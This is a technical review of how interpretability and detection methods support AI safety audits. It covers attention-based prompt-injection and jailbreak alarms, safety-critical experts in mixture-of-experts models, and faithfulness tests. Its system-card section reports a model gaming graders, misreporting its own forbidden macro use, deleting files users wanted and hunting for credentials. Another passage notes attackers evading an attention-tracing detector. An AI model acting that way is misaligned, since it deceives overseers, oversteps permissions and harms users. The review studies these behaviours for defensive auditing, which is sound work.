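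*Spectral Guardrails* reports an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.99 across seven models for a detector that treats attention weights as connections in a graph. It also goes well beyond detection and presents a proof that any successful injection must make this graph less well connected. The detector's accuracy doesn't depend on this proof. The proof has to assume some link between attention and behaviour, because two models with identical attention weights can give different answers if their value vectors differ.

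*AttentionDefense* (Siska and Sankaran, 2025) describes its detector for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules, as explainable. A classifier uses how much attention the last layer of a small language model gives to each word of the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. With Microsoft's Phi-2 and a threshold strict enough that over 99% of alarms are correct, the detector reached an F1 score of 0.86, meaning it caught about 76% of jailbreaks. With the newer Phi-3.5-mini, the score fell to 0.62, or about 45% of jailbreaks. The attention pattern was less useful in the model that behaved more safely, since Phi-3.5-mini gave a refusal or other safe reply to 41% of the new jailbreaks in the test and Phi-2 to only 8%. And if the small model guards a larger one, its attention plays no part in computing the larger model's answer, so a map of that attention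 can't explain the answer.

### Alarms for hallucination

Other detectors use attention to find hallucinations, which are statements that a model makes up. In *PAS*, Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025) studied models that describe images and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. Their score is the total attention from an object word to the text the model has already written, averaged over the heads of the first layer. A higher score means the model is more likely to have invented the object. Its AUROC averaged 0.85 across three models and two sets of images.

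Hoang-Xuan and colleagues argue that this kind of attention can "quantify how much each token types affect generation", since the weights sum to one and tokens can exchange information only through attention. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the weights leave out the value vectors.

Their results show why detecting hallucinations can't establish which tokens cause them. On one of the image sets, first-layer attention to the model's own text had an average AUROC of 0.848. The averages were 0.847 for attention to the user's instruction, 0.835 for the start token and 0.821 for the image, and in these three cases low attention was the warning sign. Because the weights sum to one, attention that leaves one group must go to another, so all four scores can detect hallucinations whichever group is responsible. Text length may also contribute. The score for the model's own text adds up attention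 over every word written so far, so it tends to grow as a description gets longer. If models invent more objects late in a description, a word's position alone would be a fairly good detector.

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues also tried a measure closer to influence. They replaced the image with others from the same collection and checked how much the model's score for the object changed. The average AUROC was 0.82, slightly below that of attention, though swapping images worked better on MiniGPT-4, one of the three models (0.88 and 0.87 on the two image sets, against 0.86 and 0.85 for attention). Swapping also needs an extra run of the model for each of the 20 or 80 replacement images. So a more direct measure of influence isn't always a better alarm, since a model can rely heavily on an image and still misread it.

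For text, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, found a warning sign that seems to point the other way. When Llama-3.1-8B wrongly answered that Henry VIII holds a falcon in a portrait, one head's attention to the preceding word dropped sharply at "falcon". Their method picks the head in each layer that attends most to the preceding token, and computes a confidence for token i:

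cᵢ = α·pᵢ + (1 − α)·aᵢ·cᵢ₋₁

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token, aᵢ is the selected head's attention to the preceding token, and α sets the balance between the two terms. A drop in attention lowers the confidence, so the warning sign here is less attention to the word the model has just written, whereas in image descriptions it is more attention to the model's own text. Both can be true, because they concern different models, heads and ranges of text, but together they don't support a general rule that relying on its own words makes a model hallucinate. Vazhentsev and colleagues describe the pattern as a correlation, although the formula treats attention as a stand-in for how much a token depends on the one before it.

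### Using value vectors to explain an alarm

*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) distinguishes weights from effects more carefully. Its detector, SinkProbe, averages the attention each token receives from itself and later tokens, then passes the highest few averages from every head to a classifier trained on correct and hallucinated answers. Across four models and seven datasets, SinkProbe had the best AUROC in 23 of 28 combinations, with values from about 0.76 to 0.90. Its lead over the next-best attention method was usually around 1%, often less than the variation between test runs.

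The alarm uses only weights, but Binkowski and colleagues use value vectors to explain why some sinks are informative and others aren't. A typical sink has a short value vector and adds little to a head's output, so they argue that the useful sinks should be those with long vectors, which can dominate it. When trained to use as few inputs as possible, the classifier kept only 1 to 4% of them. In the middle of a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the layers the classifier relied on most were also those where attention outputs were longer for hallucinated answers than for correct ones. In some other layers, the classifier's reliance did not match this difference in length.

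This is indirect evidence about the length of the value vectors, because an attention output can also be long when the vectors in the sum point the same way or when one of them has nearly all the weight. Binkowski and colleagues say that their finding doesn't establish a cause, and they propose removing heads or altering sinks to see whether hallucinations decrease. Still, they consider the vectors that the weights multiply, which the argument from weights that sum to one leaves out.

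### What a user can say when an alarm fires

When Attention Tracker fires, the selected heads are attending less to the instruction than they usually do on harmless inputs, a pattern that was more common among attacks in validation. The alarm doesn't show that the model has ignored its instruction, or that a highlighted sentence made it do so. To support that, a user would have to remove the suspicious text, run the model again and compare the answers.

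The probability that an alarm is correct can't be determined from the AUROC alone, because it also depends on the threshold and on how common attacks are. Suppose an alarm catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless texts, and one text in 1,000 is an attack. Among 100,000 texts, it will flag 90 attacks and 4,995 harmless texts, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. That may be enough to justify a closer check, but not to accuse the sender.

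Because these alarms depend on correlations, users should validate them again whenever the correlation might have changed:

- **A new or retrained model.** AttentionDefense lost much of its accuracy between Phi-2 and Phi-3.5-mini.
- **A new prompt or template.** Siska and Sankaran warn that any change to the system prompt means generating the training data again.
- **Longer or differently structured inputs,** especially a move from short prompts to tool outputs.
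- **A new task.** Hoang-Xuan and colleagues tested only open-ended image descriptions and don't know whether their score works when users ask specific questions.
- **New software.** Kawasaki and Lee found that the original Attention Tracker code could add a second start token and count the attention on the wrong words.
- **Attackers who know about the alarm.** *AttnTrace* (2025), which uses attention to trace an output back to malicious text, includes a test in which an attacker optimises that text to produce the desired output while attracting little attention.

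The new validation has to use labelled attacks or hallucinations from the new conditions. Checking the attention weights alone isn't enough, because retraining can change the value vectors and later layers while barely changing the attention weights. The alarm would then fire as often as before, but on texts that no longer have the same effect.

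## Which other safety audits inherit the error?

An alarm only has to tell attacks from normal inputs. Many safety audits go further and name the part of a model, or the sentence in its reasoning, that produced a dangerous behaviour or prevented it. Four questions help to judge such a claim:

1. What number does the audit read?
2. What does the model multiply by that number?
3. Did anyone measure the multiplied quantity?
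4. Did anyone then remove, replace or change the item and measure the behaviour?

Attention Tracker measures attention weights but leaves out the value vectors they multiply, and it doesn't test its measure with an intervention. An audit that leaves out the vectors can make up for it by intervening on the model, because the effect of an intervention already depends on the vectors and the later layers. But the intervention has to test the claim that the audit makes.

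### Experts labelled safety-critical

Researchers looking for the experts that make a mixture-of-experts model refuse or comply with harmful requests usually start by counting how often the router selects each expert. This count leaves out the routing weight and the expert's output, and Engmann and colleagues found that it doesn't predict which expert's removal does more damage at a single token.

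*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) compared ten benign and ten harmful prompts on Mixtral 8x7B, which has 32 layers of eight experts. Selection frequency barely differed between the two groups. It took 151 of the 256 experts to cover 80% of the total selection frequency for an average benign prompt, and 154 for an average harmful one.

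Siddiky also scored experts by the gradient of the model's prediction loss with respect to the router's parameters. This gradient depends on the experts' outputs and on later layers, so it includes some of what the count omits. By this measure, 52 experts made up 80% of the total for benign prompts, and 58 experts did for harmful ones.

Part of that contrast comes from the scoring. Siddiky scaled the frequencies to sum to one in every layer, so reaching 80% requires experts from at least 26 layers. The gradients had no such limit, and on benign prompts the top score in the last layer was about 90 times the top score in the first. The gradients didn't separate the groups well either, since both groups shared eight of their ten highest-scoring experts. The gradients may identify experts that matter for predicting any text.

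Siddiky then suppressed the five experts that most favoured benign prompts and counted refusals on 100 harmful prompts. Refusals fell from 24 to 14 with the experts chosen by frequency, and from 34 to 22 with those chosen by gradient. Both starting counts come from the unmodified model, yet they differ by 10, which is about as much as suppression changed them. In the first run, 18 prompts changed from refusal to compliance and 8 changed the other way, compared with 15 and 3 in the second. A sign test gives p-values of about 0.08 and 0.008, so only the second result is clearly more than chance. Siddiky reports no run with five random experts, so it remains possible that suppressing any five would have weakened refusals.

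### Restoring and transplanting experts

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, tested their experts much more thoroughly. They paired harmful requests the model refused with jailbreak versions that worked, and called an expert safety-critical if the router selected it more often on the jailbreaks. They then alternated between training only these experts to refuse and training the router to route jailbreaks like the refused originals.

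They measure success by harmlessness, the share of replies to jailbreaks that another model judges harmless. In the trained OLMoE, restoring the selected experts to their original parameters cut harmlessness from 1.00 to 0.31, while restoring an equal number of random experts left it at 0.92. Copying the trained experts into the original model raised harmlessness from 0.10 to 0.74.

These tests show that most of the new refusal behaviour is stored in the changed parameters, but not that the routing statistic had found the experts responsible for the old behaviour. Training changed only the selected experts, so a random set consists mostly of unchanged experts, and restoring those does nothing. If Liang and colleagues had picked the experts at random and trained them successfully, both tests could have given similar results.

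Training random experts instead is a better test of the selection. Liang and colleagues did this, and they list lower general ability and more refusals of harmless requests as the drawbacks. So the selection seems to reduce side effects, which is useful but a different claim.

The nearest evidence on whether the selected experts made the original model comply comes from SteerMoE, a baseline in the same paper. SteerMoE also picks experts by differences in activation, then steers the router away from them without any training. It raised harmlessness by only 0.02 to 0.04 on each of three attacks, in both OLMoE and Qwen3-30B. Its selection rule is not identical, and other experts may have taken over. Still, the result suggests that an expert can be a good place to train in refusals even if it didn't cause the original model to comply.

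The selection statistic is also noisy. Between 86% and 96% of the selected experts were in the first four of OLMoE's 16 layers, although the average difference in frequency was about as large in every layer. Early layers supplied most of the selections because their frequencies varied more from batch to batch. (The paper elsewhere describes the selection as 10 to 15% of the experts in each layer, which doesn't fit this pattern.)

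As a cross-check, Liang and colleagues ranked the experts by integrated gradients, which multiply a slope by a change. The top 128 overlapped with the frequency-based selection at 0.58 to 0.66, where identical sets score 1 and random sets would score 0.07. If both methods favour the first four layers, random picks from those layers would overlap at 0.33, so the agreement still exceeds chance, but by less than the 0.07 baseline suggests. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that activation patching, or including the size of the routing weight, might identify the experts better.

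One of their experiments does test routing directly. They trained every parameter of another copy of OLMoE to refuse, then forced it to use the original model's routing while it read the prompt. Harmlessness fell from at least 0.99 to between 0.54 and 0.61, so the choice of experts influenced refusals in that model. In the model with selectively trained experts, harmlessness fell by only 0.04 to 0.06, but its routing had stayed closer to the original, so the intervention changed less.

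### Sentences that later reasoning attends to

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and auditors want to know which sentence decided the outcome. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports that 87% of the samples in which a model gave in to the user contained at least one sentence of high importance, compared with 13% of correct samples. The paper calls such sentences necessary for the wrong conclusion. Attention weights alone could not support this claim, because it concerns what the model would have concluded without those sentences.

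In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared attention with two kinds of experiment, using 20 solutions to maths problems, averaging 144 sentences each, from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Some attention heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences. A sentence's attention score is the average attention it gets through these heads from sentences at least four places later.

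In the first experiment, resampling, they restarted the model 100 times from just before a sentence, kept the runs where the new sentence had a different meaning, and compared the results with runs that kept the original. In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed converting the number to decimal in its fourteenth sentence, which led to the correct answer, 19. Resampling identified this sentence as the most important in the solution.

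The second experiment blocked all attention to a sentence, in every head and layer, and measured how the predictions for each later sentence changed.

| Measures compared | Mean rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attention score and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Attention score and suppression | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Suppression and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
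| Suppression and resampling, pairs under five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

A correlation of 0.22 means that one ranking accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other, which is too little to identify the sentence that decided a particular answer. But the two experiments, resampling and suppression, agree with each other barely more than attention agrees with them, so the low figures don't show that attention is an especially bad measure. Resampling lets the model write a different continuation and measures a sentence's total effect, while suppression keeps the later text fixed and measures its direct effect. Resampling also has random noise, which lowers its correlation with any other measure.

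The measures agree better on types of sentence. Sentences that make plans or express doubt scored high on both attention and resampling. Sentences that check earlier work also attracted much attention but scored lower on resampling. A sentence's position also complicates its attention score. A later sentence competes with more preceding sentences for attention, but it is also closer to the sentences that follow it. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that this invalidated their results, though they corrected for it only by ignoring the nearest sentences.

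They also tested the receiver heads by removing 512 of the model's 1,920 heads. Accuracy fell from 64.1% to 27.7% when they removed receiver heads, and to 37.3% when they removed mostly other heads from the same layers. When they removed 256 heads, accuracy was 48.8% and 52.7% respectively, with widely overlapping intervals. Receiver heads therefore appear to matter somewhat more than other heads, but this doesn't show that the sentences they attend to most are the ones that matter.

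Bogdan and colleagues say that attention weights alone are not a causal measure, and recommend their score because it takes little compute. Others who adopt the method can lose this caveat. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) uses only the attention score and says that this score "identifies which sentences are influential".

*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) takes a similar step in a study of stories about what characters know and believe. Three PhD students marked the sentences sufficient to answer each of 100 questions, and in 89% of cases the marked sentences were among the three that got the most attention in the last layer. The paper concludes that the model concentrates its attention on the "minimal causal cues" that people use. But the test measures agreement with people. To find out whether the model used those sentences, the researchers would have to change them and see whether the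 answer changed.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) presents a more direct method, AttriCoT. It measures how interventions affect the sentence the model actually wrote. It also fits a causal model that can use more than removing one sentence at a time, which helps when two sentences state the same intermediate result.

*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) uses attention only to select candidate heads for testing. It looked for heads whose strongest attention moved when a model switched between reasoning and answering directly, then removed their outputs and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random heads per layer. The comparison measures changes in internal representations, so showing that refusals also change would require a further test.

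### Attribution graphs with fixed attention

An attribution graph traces an output back through a model's learned features, with an arrow for each feature's contribution to a later one. To make the contributions add up, researchers usually record the attention weights and treat them as constants. The graphs include the vectors that an attention map leaves out, but they omit changes in the weights. If removing a feature changes both a token's weight w and its value vector v, the token's contribution changes by

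Δ(wv) = w·Δv + v·Δw + Δw·Δv

and the graph captures only the first term.

Suppose a head attends to three answer options, with a weight of 0.8 on B and 0.1 on each of the others, because a "correct answer" feature raises B's attention score. If the feature has no effect on B's value vector, the graph attributes no influence to it through this head. Yet without the feature, the three scores would be equal and B's weight would fall to 0.33.

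Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention scores. A head computes its score for two positions by multiplying their residual streams through a trained matrix. Writing each stream as a sum of features therefore splits the score into one term for each pair of features, plus terms for biases and for whatever the features don't capture. They also calculated how much each head contributes to an arrow in the graph, counting both the attention weight and the vector the head moves.

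The extension helped explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku judged whether a banana is yellow or red. Both answers drew on fairly generic features at the word "banana", which didn't explain why one was yes and the other no. The difference came from the attention heads, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour matched and another when it didn't. Kamath and colleagues altered only the inputs to these heads' attention calculation, weakening the "yellow" feature and adding "red", and the answer changed from yes to no.

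In another test, the model completed a sentence about "Aunt Sally". When the researchers removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from the attention calculation of 3 to 10% of the heads, the model began to predict generic aunt names. They needed fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention of all the other heads, apparently because those heads otherwise compensate.

Explaining a token's attention score still doesn't explain its attention weight, because softmax makes positions compete, and a token can gain attention when another token's score falls. Kamath and colleagues can find such effects only by looking for them by hand. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) accounts for one property of softmax, that raising all scores equally has no effect, by measuring how unevenly a component changes the scores across positions. It compares its interaction scores with the results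 of 156 knockout experiments on a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

Other methods split attention scores differently. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides them among pieces of the model's parameters, and *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* looks for the signals that make a head attend to a pair of tokens. Even a complete explanation of why a head attended to particular tokens would not show that the model's answer depended on that head.

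Attribution graphs still commonly treat attention as fixed. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) does this, and so does *DifFRACT* (2026), which studies an image generator and states that its graph doesn't explain why the model attends where it does. This limitation matters for audits because Anthropic listed attribution graphs among the tools for its alignment assessment in a February 2026 system card, the report a developer publishes about a model's tests.

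### What system cards test

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview uses feature activations both to flag transcripts for review and to help explain the model's behavior. To flag transcripts, researchers recorded the highest activation of selected features in each training transcript and took the top 1%. They discarded groups of transcripts where, for example, the model was only reading about the concept, and reviewed the most worrying transcripts by hand. In one flagged transcript, the model searched for files about how its task would be scored while a "strategic manipulation" feature was active. The search is visible in the transcript, so the finding doesn't depend on what the feature caused.

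To explain destructive actions, such as deleting files the user wanted to keep, the researchers then used steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations or subtracts one from them. They cut off real transcripts just before the action and let the model continue. Adding directions for calm or relaxed emotions made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while directions for frustration or caution had the opposite effect. Consistent with this, the positive emotion directions in unsteered transcripts were more active before destructive actions than before harmless ones.

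Another feature's activation didn't match its effects under steering. In one transcript, a feature for unsafe and risky code was active while the model searched a computer's memory for credentials. Strongly amplifying the feature made the model stop and refuse, although its activation might suggest that it was driving the search. Weakening it also reduced the search, because the model then used ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and stronger amplification suppressed it. The activation alone couldn't have revealed these effects. Anthropic also found no clear correlation between how much features' activations shifted during later training and their effects under steering.

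Some of the card's findings come with controls. When researchers suppressed directions linked to the model's awareness of being tested, misaligned behaviour rose moderately, with the largest effect on cooperation with human misuse. Random directions had smaller or statistically insignificant effects. Other findings have no causal test. In one training episode, the model used forbidden macros but added a variable declaring that it had used none. A tool that translates activations into words suggested that the model was thinking about how to fool a grader. Anthropic states that it did not test whether such hidden thoughts affected the output.

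Anthropic had used steering in the same way on an earlier model. *Tim Hua's Shortform* notes that features related to evaluations became more active during Claude Sonnet 4.5's later training. Transformer's news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that suppressing such features made the model mention being tested much less often and in some cases increased misaligned behaviour. This supports the claim that the features affect the model's behaviour, which the rise in activation alone would not show.

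A claim about awareness needs less evidence than a claim about causes. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive. An active feature can support this if its label is right, but showing that the awareness encouraged or discouraged the action would require an intervention. These examples all come from one company, so they don't show how other laboratories check such findings.

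### How exposed each kind of audit is

The ratings below are judgements about the usual causal conclusion when nobody has run the available check.

| Audit | Number read | Quantity omitted | Check available | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical experts, by frequency | How often the router selects the expert | Routing weight, expert's output, effect on refusal | Remove the expert from the original model and compare with random experts | High |
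| Safety-critical experts, by gradient | Slope of the prediction loss | Size of the actual change, link to refusal | The same removal test | Fairly high |
| Key sentences in reasoning | Attention from later sentences | Value vectors, effect on later text | Resample the sentence or block attention to it | High for any single sentence |
| Attribution graphs | Contributions with attention held fixed | Changes in the attention weights | Attribute the attention scores, then steer the features involved | High if the answer depends on where the model attends, otherwise moderate |
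| Feature activations in transcripts | Strength of a labelled feature | Direction and size of its effect | Steer at several strengths and compare with random directions | Low for an alarm, high for a cause |
| Attention alarms for prompt injection | Attention on the instruction and the data | Value vectors | Remove the suspicious text and run the model again | Low for an alarm, high for a cause |
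| Crosscoder comparison of two models | Relative length of decoder directions | Whether the other model's activations contain the feature | Latent scaling, then a test on behaviour | High with an L1 penalty, lower with BatchTopK |

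## Which faithfulness tests catch the error?

Faithfulness tests check an explanation against what the model computed, usually by changing something and measuring the output. Whether a test exposes an error that a map of weights hides depends on what the researcher changes, what they hold fixed and which claim they are testing.

### Three kinds of claim

Suppose a chatbot refuses a request, and one attention head puts a large weight on the word "explosive". A researcher could make three claims about this, one for each rung of Pearl's ladder:

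1. The head attends more to such words in prompts that the model refuses (an association).
2. Zeroing the value vectors of such words lowers the refusal rate over a set of prompts (the effect of an intervention).
3. The model would have answered this particular prompt if that word's vector had been zero (a counterfactual).

An attention weight supports only the association. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to name the estimand (the quantity being estimated) and the interventions that define it. Without these, "importance" is ambiguous. In the three-item example from the start of the report, zeroing item 1 and deleting it moved the score in opposite directions.

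They also ask which alternatives the evidence leaves open. For a bare weight, these include a contribution of any size and either sign.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactuals much harder to establish than interventions, because a counterfactual requires a model of what stays the same in the imagined case. That view may be too strict for a network that runs without random sampling. The prompt and the parameters fully determine what such a network computes, so rerunning the same prompt with one change arguably answers the counterfactual question, provided the researcher states what was held fixed.

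A pilot study of 50 interpretability papers found that about half of 186 claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The exact share is uncertain because it ranged from 34% to 66% depending on which language model rated the claims.

### Removing the top or the bottom of a ranking

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two scores that later studies have widely adopted. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives to its prediction on text x, and let r be the words an explanation ranks highest. Then

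comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

If the probability is 0.90 for the whole text, 0.55 without the top words and 0.85 with only the top words, comprehensiveness is 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.05. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency, because removing the bottom-ranked words should barely change the probability. DeYoung and colleagues averaged each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

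The table gives comprehensiveness scores for models that put an attention layer on top of BERT. LIME fits a simple model to the predictions on altered copies of the text.

| Task | Random | Attention | Gradient | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.058 | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 |
| Fact checking | 0.034 | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 |
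| Sentence inference | 0.081 | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 |

Attention did clearly better than random on film reviews but barely better on the next three tasks. LIME's lead is less surprising given that it learns from altered texts much like those in the test.

A ranking can fail this test and still look right to people. On articles about clinical trials, DeYoung and colleagues measured how well each ranking picked out the words that human annotators had marked as evidence. Attention scored 0.506 and random ranking scored 0.014. But removing the words with the most attention left the prediction almost unchanged (−0.002, compared with −0.001 for random words). The model was a poor classifier, so its predictions may not have depended on the evidence that received attention.

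Low comprehensiveness shows that a ranking is bad but not why. To find the reason, researchers can compare rankings that differ by one factor, as Cunningham and Muça Cirone did when they added length and then direction to the attention weight.

Huang and Chan describe two ways to run a removal test, which together separate the effect of losing an item's content from the effect of re-weighting. With fixed routing, the model reuses the attention weights from the original run, so the output changes mainly because the content is missing. With dynamic routing, the model recomputes the weights, so the result also includes the effect of attention moving elsewhere. A large difference between the two results would suggest that the item matters because it holds attention, as a sink might.

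### Leaving out one item at a time

The leave-one-out score of item i is

f(x) − f(x without i)

where f is the output of interest. For a language model that answers from several documents, *AttriBoT* (2024) uses the log-probability of the response, so the score measures how much less likely the response becomes without one of the documents. The score is specific to one input and reflects every later layer. It also needs a run of the model for each item, plus one for the full input.

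Relevance propagation is an alternative that takes less computation. It divides the output score backward through the network, giving each part of a layer a share based on what it contributed. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions that handle attention differently. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the value vectors. AttnLRP gives half to the vectors and half to the weights, then traces the weights' half back through the softmax. The table shows how well several methods' scores correlated with leave-one-out scores in BERT.

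| Method | Uses value vectors | Short film-review texts (SST) | Full film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | No | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| AttnLRP | Yes | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | Yes | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Rollout scores, which combine attention weights across layers, had almost no relation to the effect of removing a word. You et al. attribute this to what attention-only methods ignore, including the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. The comparison can't separate those causes, and integrated gradients did no better even though it takes the whole network into account. Including value vectors therefore doesn't guarantee that a method's scores will match the effect of removing a word.

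On short texts, CP-LRP agreed best with the measured effects of removing words, even though it treats attention weights as fixed. This is striking because You and colleagues removed words by blocking attention to them, which raises the weights on the other words. On full reviews, though, even CP-LRP's correlation was only 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation.

Relevance scores can also depend on how a programmer writes the calculation. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, splitting the relevance equally at each multiplication gives scores of 6, 6 and 12 if the computer multiplies 2 by 3 first, and 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 by 4 first. Setting any factor to zero removes the whole 24, so each factor's leave-one-out score is 24 in either order.

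Leave-one-out isn't a perfect reference either. You et al. also removed words cumulatively, once from the most important down and once from the least important up, and measured the gap between the two curves. On full reviews, the gap was 3.14 for the leave-one-out ranking and 6.75 for CP-LRP. A long review probably expresses its verdict several times, so removing one word at a time understates the words' combined effect.

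### Patching the weights and the vectors separately

Removal tests delete content, whereas activation patching replaces it with content from a run on another prompt. In a weighted sum, a researcher can patch the weights or the vectors separately. Patching only the weights changes the sum by Σ(w′ᵢ − wᵢ)vᵢ, and patching only the vectors changes it by Σwᵢ(v′ᵢ − vᵢ). If the answer changes only when the researcher patches the vectors, the weights don't explain the difference between the two prompts' answers, however much the weights differ.

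Researchers repeat such tests over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts, as *PatchLens* notes. A successful patch shows that a component can shift the output on the tested prompts, but not that the component is necessary or the only route. Joshi and colleagues therefore endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to test both whether a patch can restore a behaviour that is absent and whether it can break one that is present.

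### Retraining after removal

A trained image classifier may fail on a picture full of grey pixels simply because it has never seen one. To avoid this problem, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a new network for each test:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method under examination.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top pixels, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
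3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and repeat this five times.
4. Compare the loss of accuracy with the loss when random pixels are replaced.

On ImageNet, replacing a random 90% of the pixels cut accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5% without retraining, but only to 63.53% with retraining. Most of the drop in accuracy without retraining therefore came from the images being unfamiliar to the model. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop identified informative pixels no better than random choice.

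However, retraining tests something different, because the new network need not work like the old one. Hooker and colleagues' own artificial data show the problem. Each example has 16 features. Four contain a faint signal that determines the label, and all 16 contain the same strong noise in different amounts. Removing the 12 features without the signal quickly lowered the original model's accuracy but did not lower a retrained model's. Hooker and colleagues took this as evidence against testing without retraining.

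But the original model did use those 12 features. In a simpler case, if x₁ is signal plus noise and x₂ is the same noise alone, the best model computes x₁ − x₂. On its own, x₂ has no information about the label, yet removing it leaves the noise in the prediction. The drop without retraining correctly showed what the original model depended on, while retraining showed which features the task requires. An auditor of an existing model needs to know what that model depends on.

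Retraining scores are also biased toward blurry maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found that, because of this bias, processing a map without using the model or the data can often improve its score. Such processing can't add information about the model, so a better score doesn't prove that the explanation is better.

### Three controls

The simplest control is to rank the items at random and remove the same number, preferably from the same layers. Without it, a large effect may show only that removing anything does damage. DeYoung and colleagues averaged over ten random rankings. Reporting the spread as well as the average shows how easily chance could produce the measured result.

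Researchers can test the interpretation on a model whose weights are meaningless by construction, such as Javadov's ordinary transformer, whose routing weights came from a software setting. If a metric indicates learned routing in such a model, it will do so in other models whether or not they learned any routing.

The strictest control is a model whose dependence on its inputs is known, such as the image network that can't use the bottom of the picture. Any importance a method assigns to the bottom is an error. The noise-cancelling example shows that knowing which features determine the label isn't enough, because the test requires knowing which features the model itself uses.

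### A procedure for checking a weight-based metric

These tests combine into a procedure that works for attention, routing weights and other weighted sums:

1. Write down the claim, the output to measure and the intervention that would test it.
2. Measure how much the weighted vectors vary in length and in their cosine with the direction the output depends on. If that direction is unknown, use the layer's output and treat the result as provisional.
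3. Rank the items by weight, by weight times length and by signed contribution.
4. Intervene on items that the rankings place differently, and on random items for comparison. Zero each item with the weights fixed, then delete it and rescale the rest.
5. Do this separately for each input, and keep the sign of every effect.
6. Report the effects with intervals, along with the number of inputs and comparisons.

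Items on which the rankings disagree are the most useful for deciding between the rankings, but testing only those items would lead to an overestimate of how often weights are misleading. Estimating that frequency requires a random sample of items.

The next table applies the procedure to the three-item example, with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a score of 0.27. A later layer outputs "yes" if the score is above zero. The last row uses a second input with the same weights but with item 2's vector reversed from (3, 0) to (−3, 0).

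| Step | Result | Omission exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the lengths | 0.14, 3.00 and 4.47 | Length |
| Multiply each weight by its length | The order changes from 1, 2, 3 to 2, 3, 1 | Length |
| Replace length with signed contribution | Item 3 changes from 0.45 to −0.40 | Direction |
| Zero each item and check the answer | Only removing item 2 changes "yes" to "no" | Later layers |
| Repeat on the second input | Item 2's average contribution is 0, but zeroing it moves the score by 0.60 both times | Averaging |

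Zeroing the item with the largest weight lowers the score by 0.07. Zeroing a random item lowers it by 0.09 on average, so choosing by weight does slightly worse than chance here. Deleting each item and rescaling instead changes the score by +0.40, −0.68 and +0.47, so item 1 matters nearly as much as item 3 in this test.

The audit of mixture-of-experts models by Engmann and colleagues gives a sense of how large a sample these tests need. With 200 token positions per test, their 95% intervals for Cohen's d extended about 0.14 to either side, which is narrow enough to rule out a strong effect but not a weak one. For an observed d of 0.06, it would take about 1,070 positions for the interval to exclude zero.

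### When is an approximation enough?

Exact patching takes one run for each combination of prompt and component, or 102,400 runs for 100 prompts and the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3-8B. Attribution patching estimates each effect as the gradient times the change in activation, so it includes both a slope and the quantity the slope multiplies. According to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), it covers all components with two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt, so 100 prompts take 200 forward and 100 backward passes.

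The estimate is good only if the output changes in a nearly straight line as the activation changes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from the rest of the network bending the effect, not from the patched component. Their reliability score compares that bend with the estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|estimate|)

Here δ is the change in activation and H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the slope changes. An R well below 1 suggests that the estimate is sound, while an R near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Calculating the curvature term takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. Zhang and Wang propose making the quick estimate for every effect, then correcting only those with a high R.

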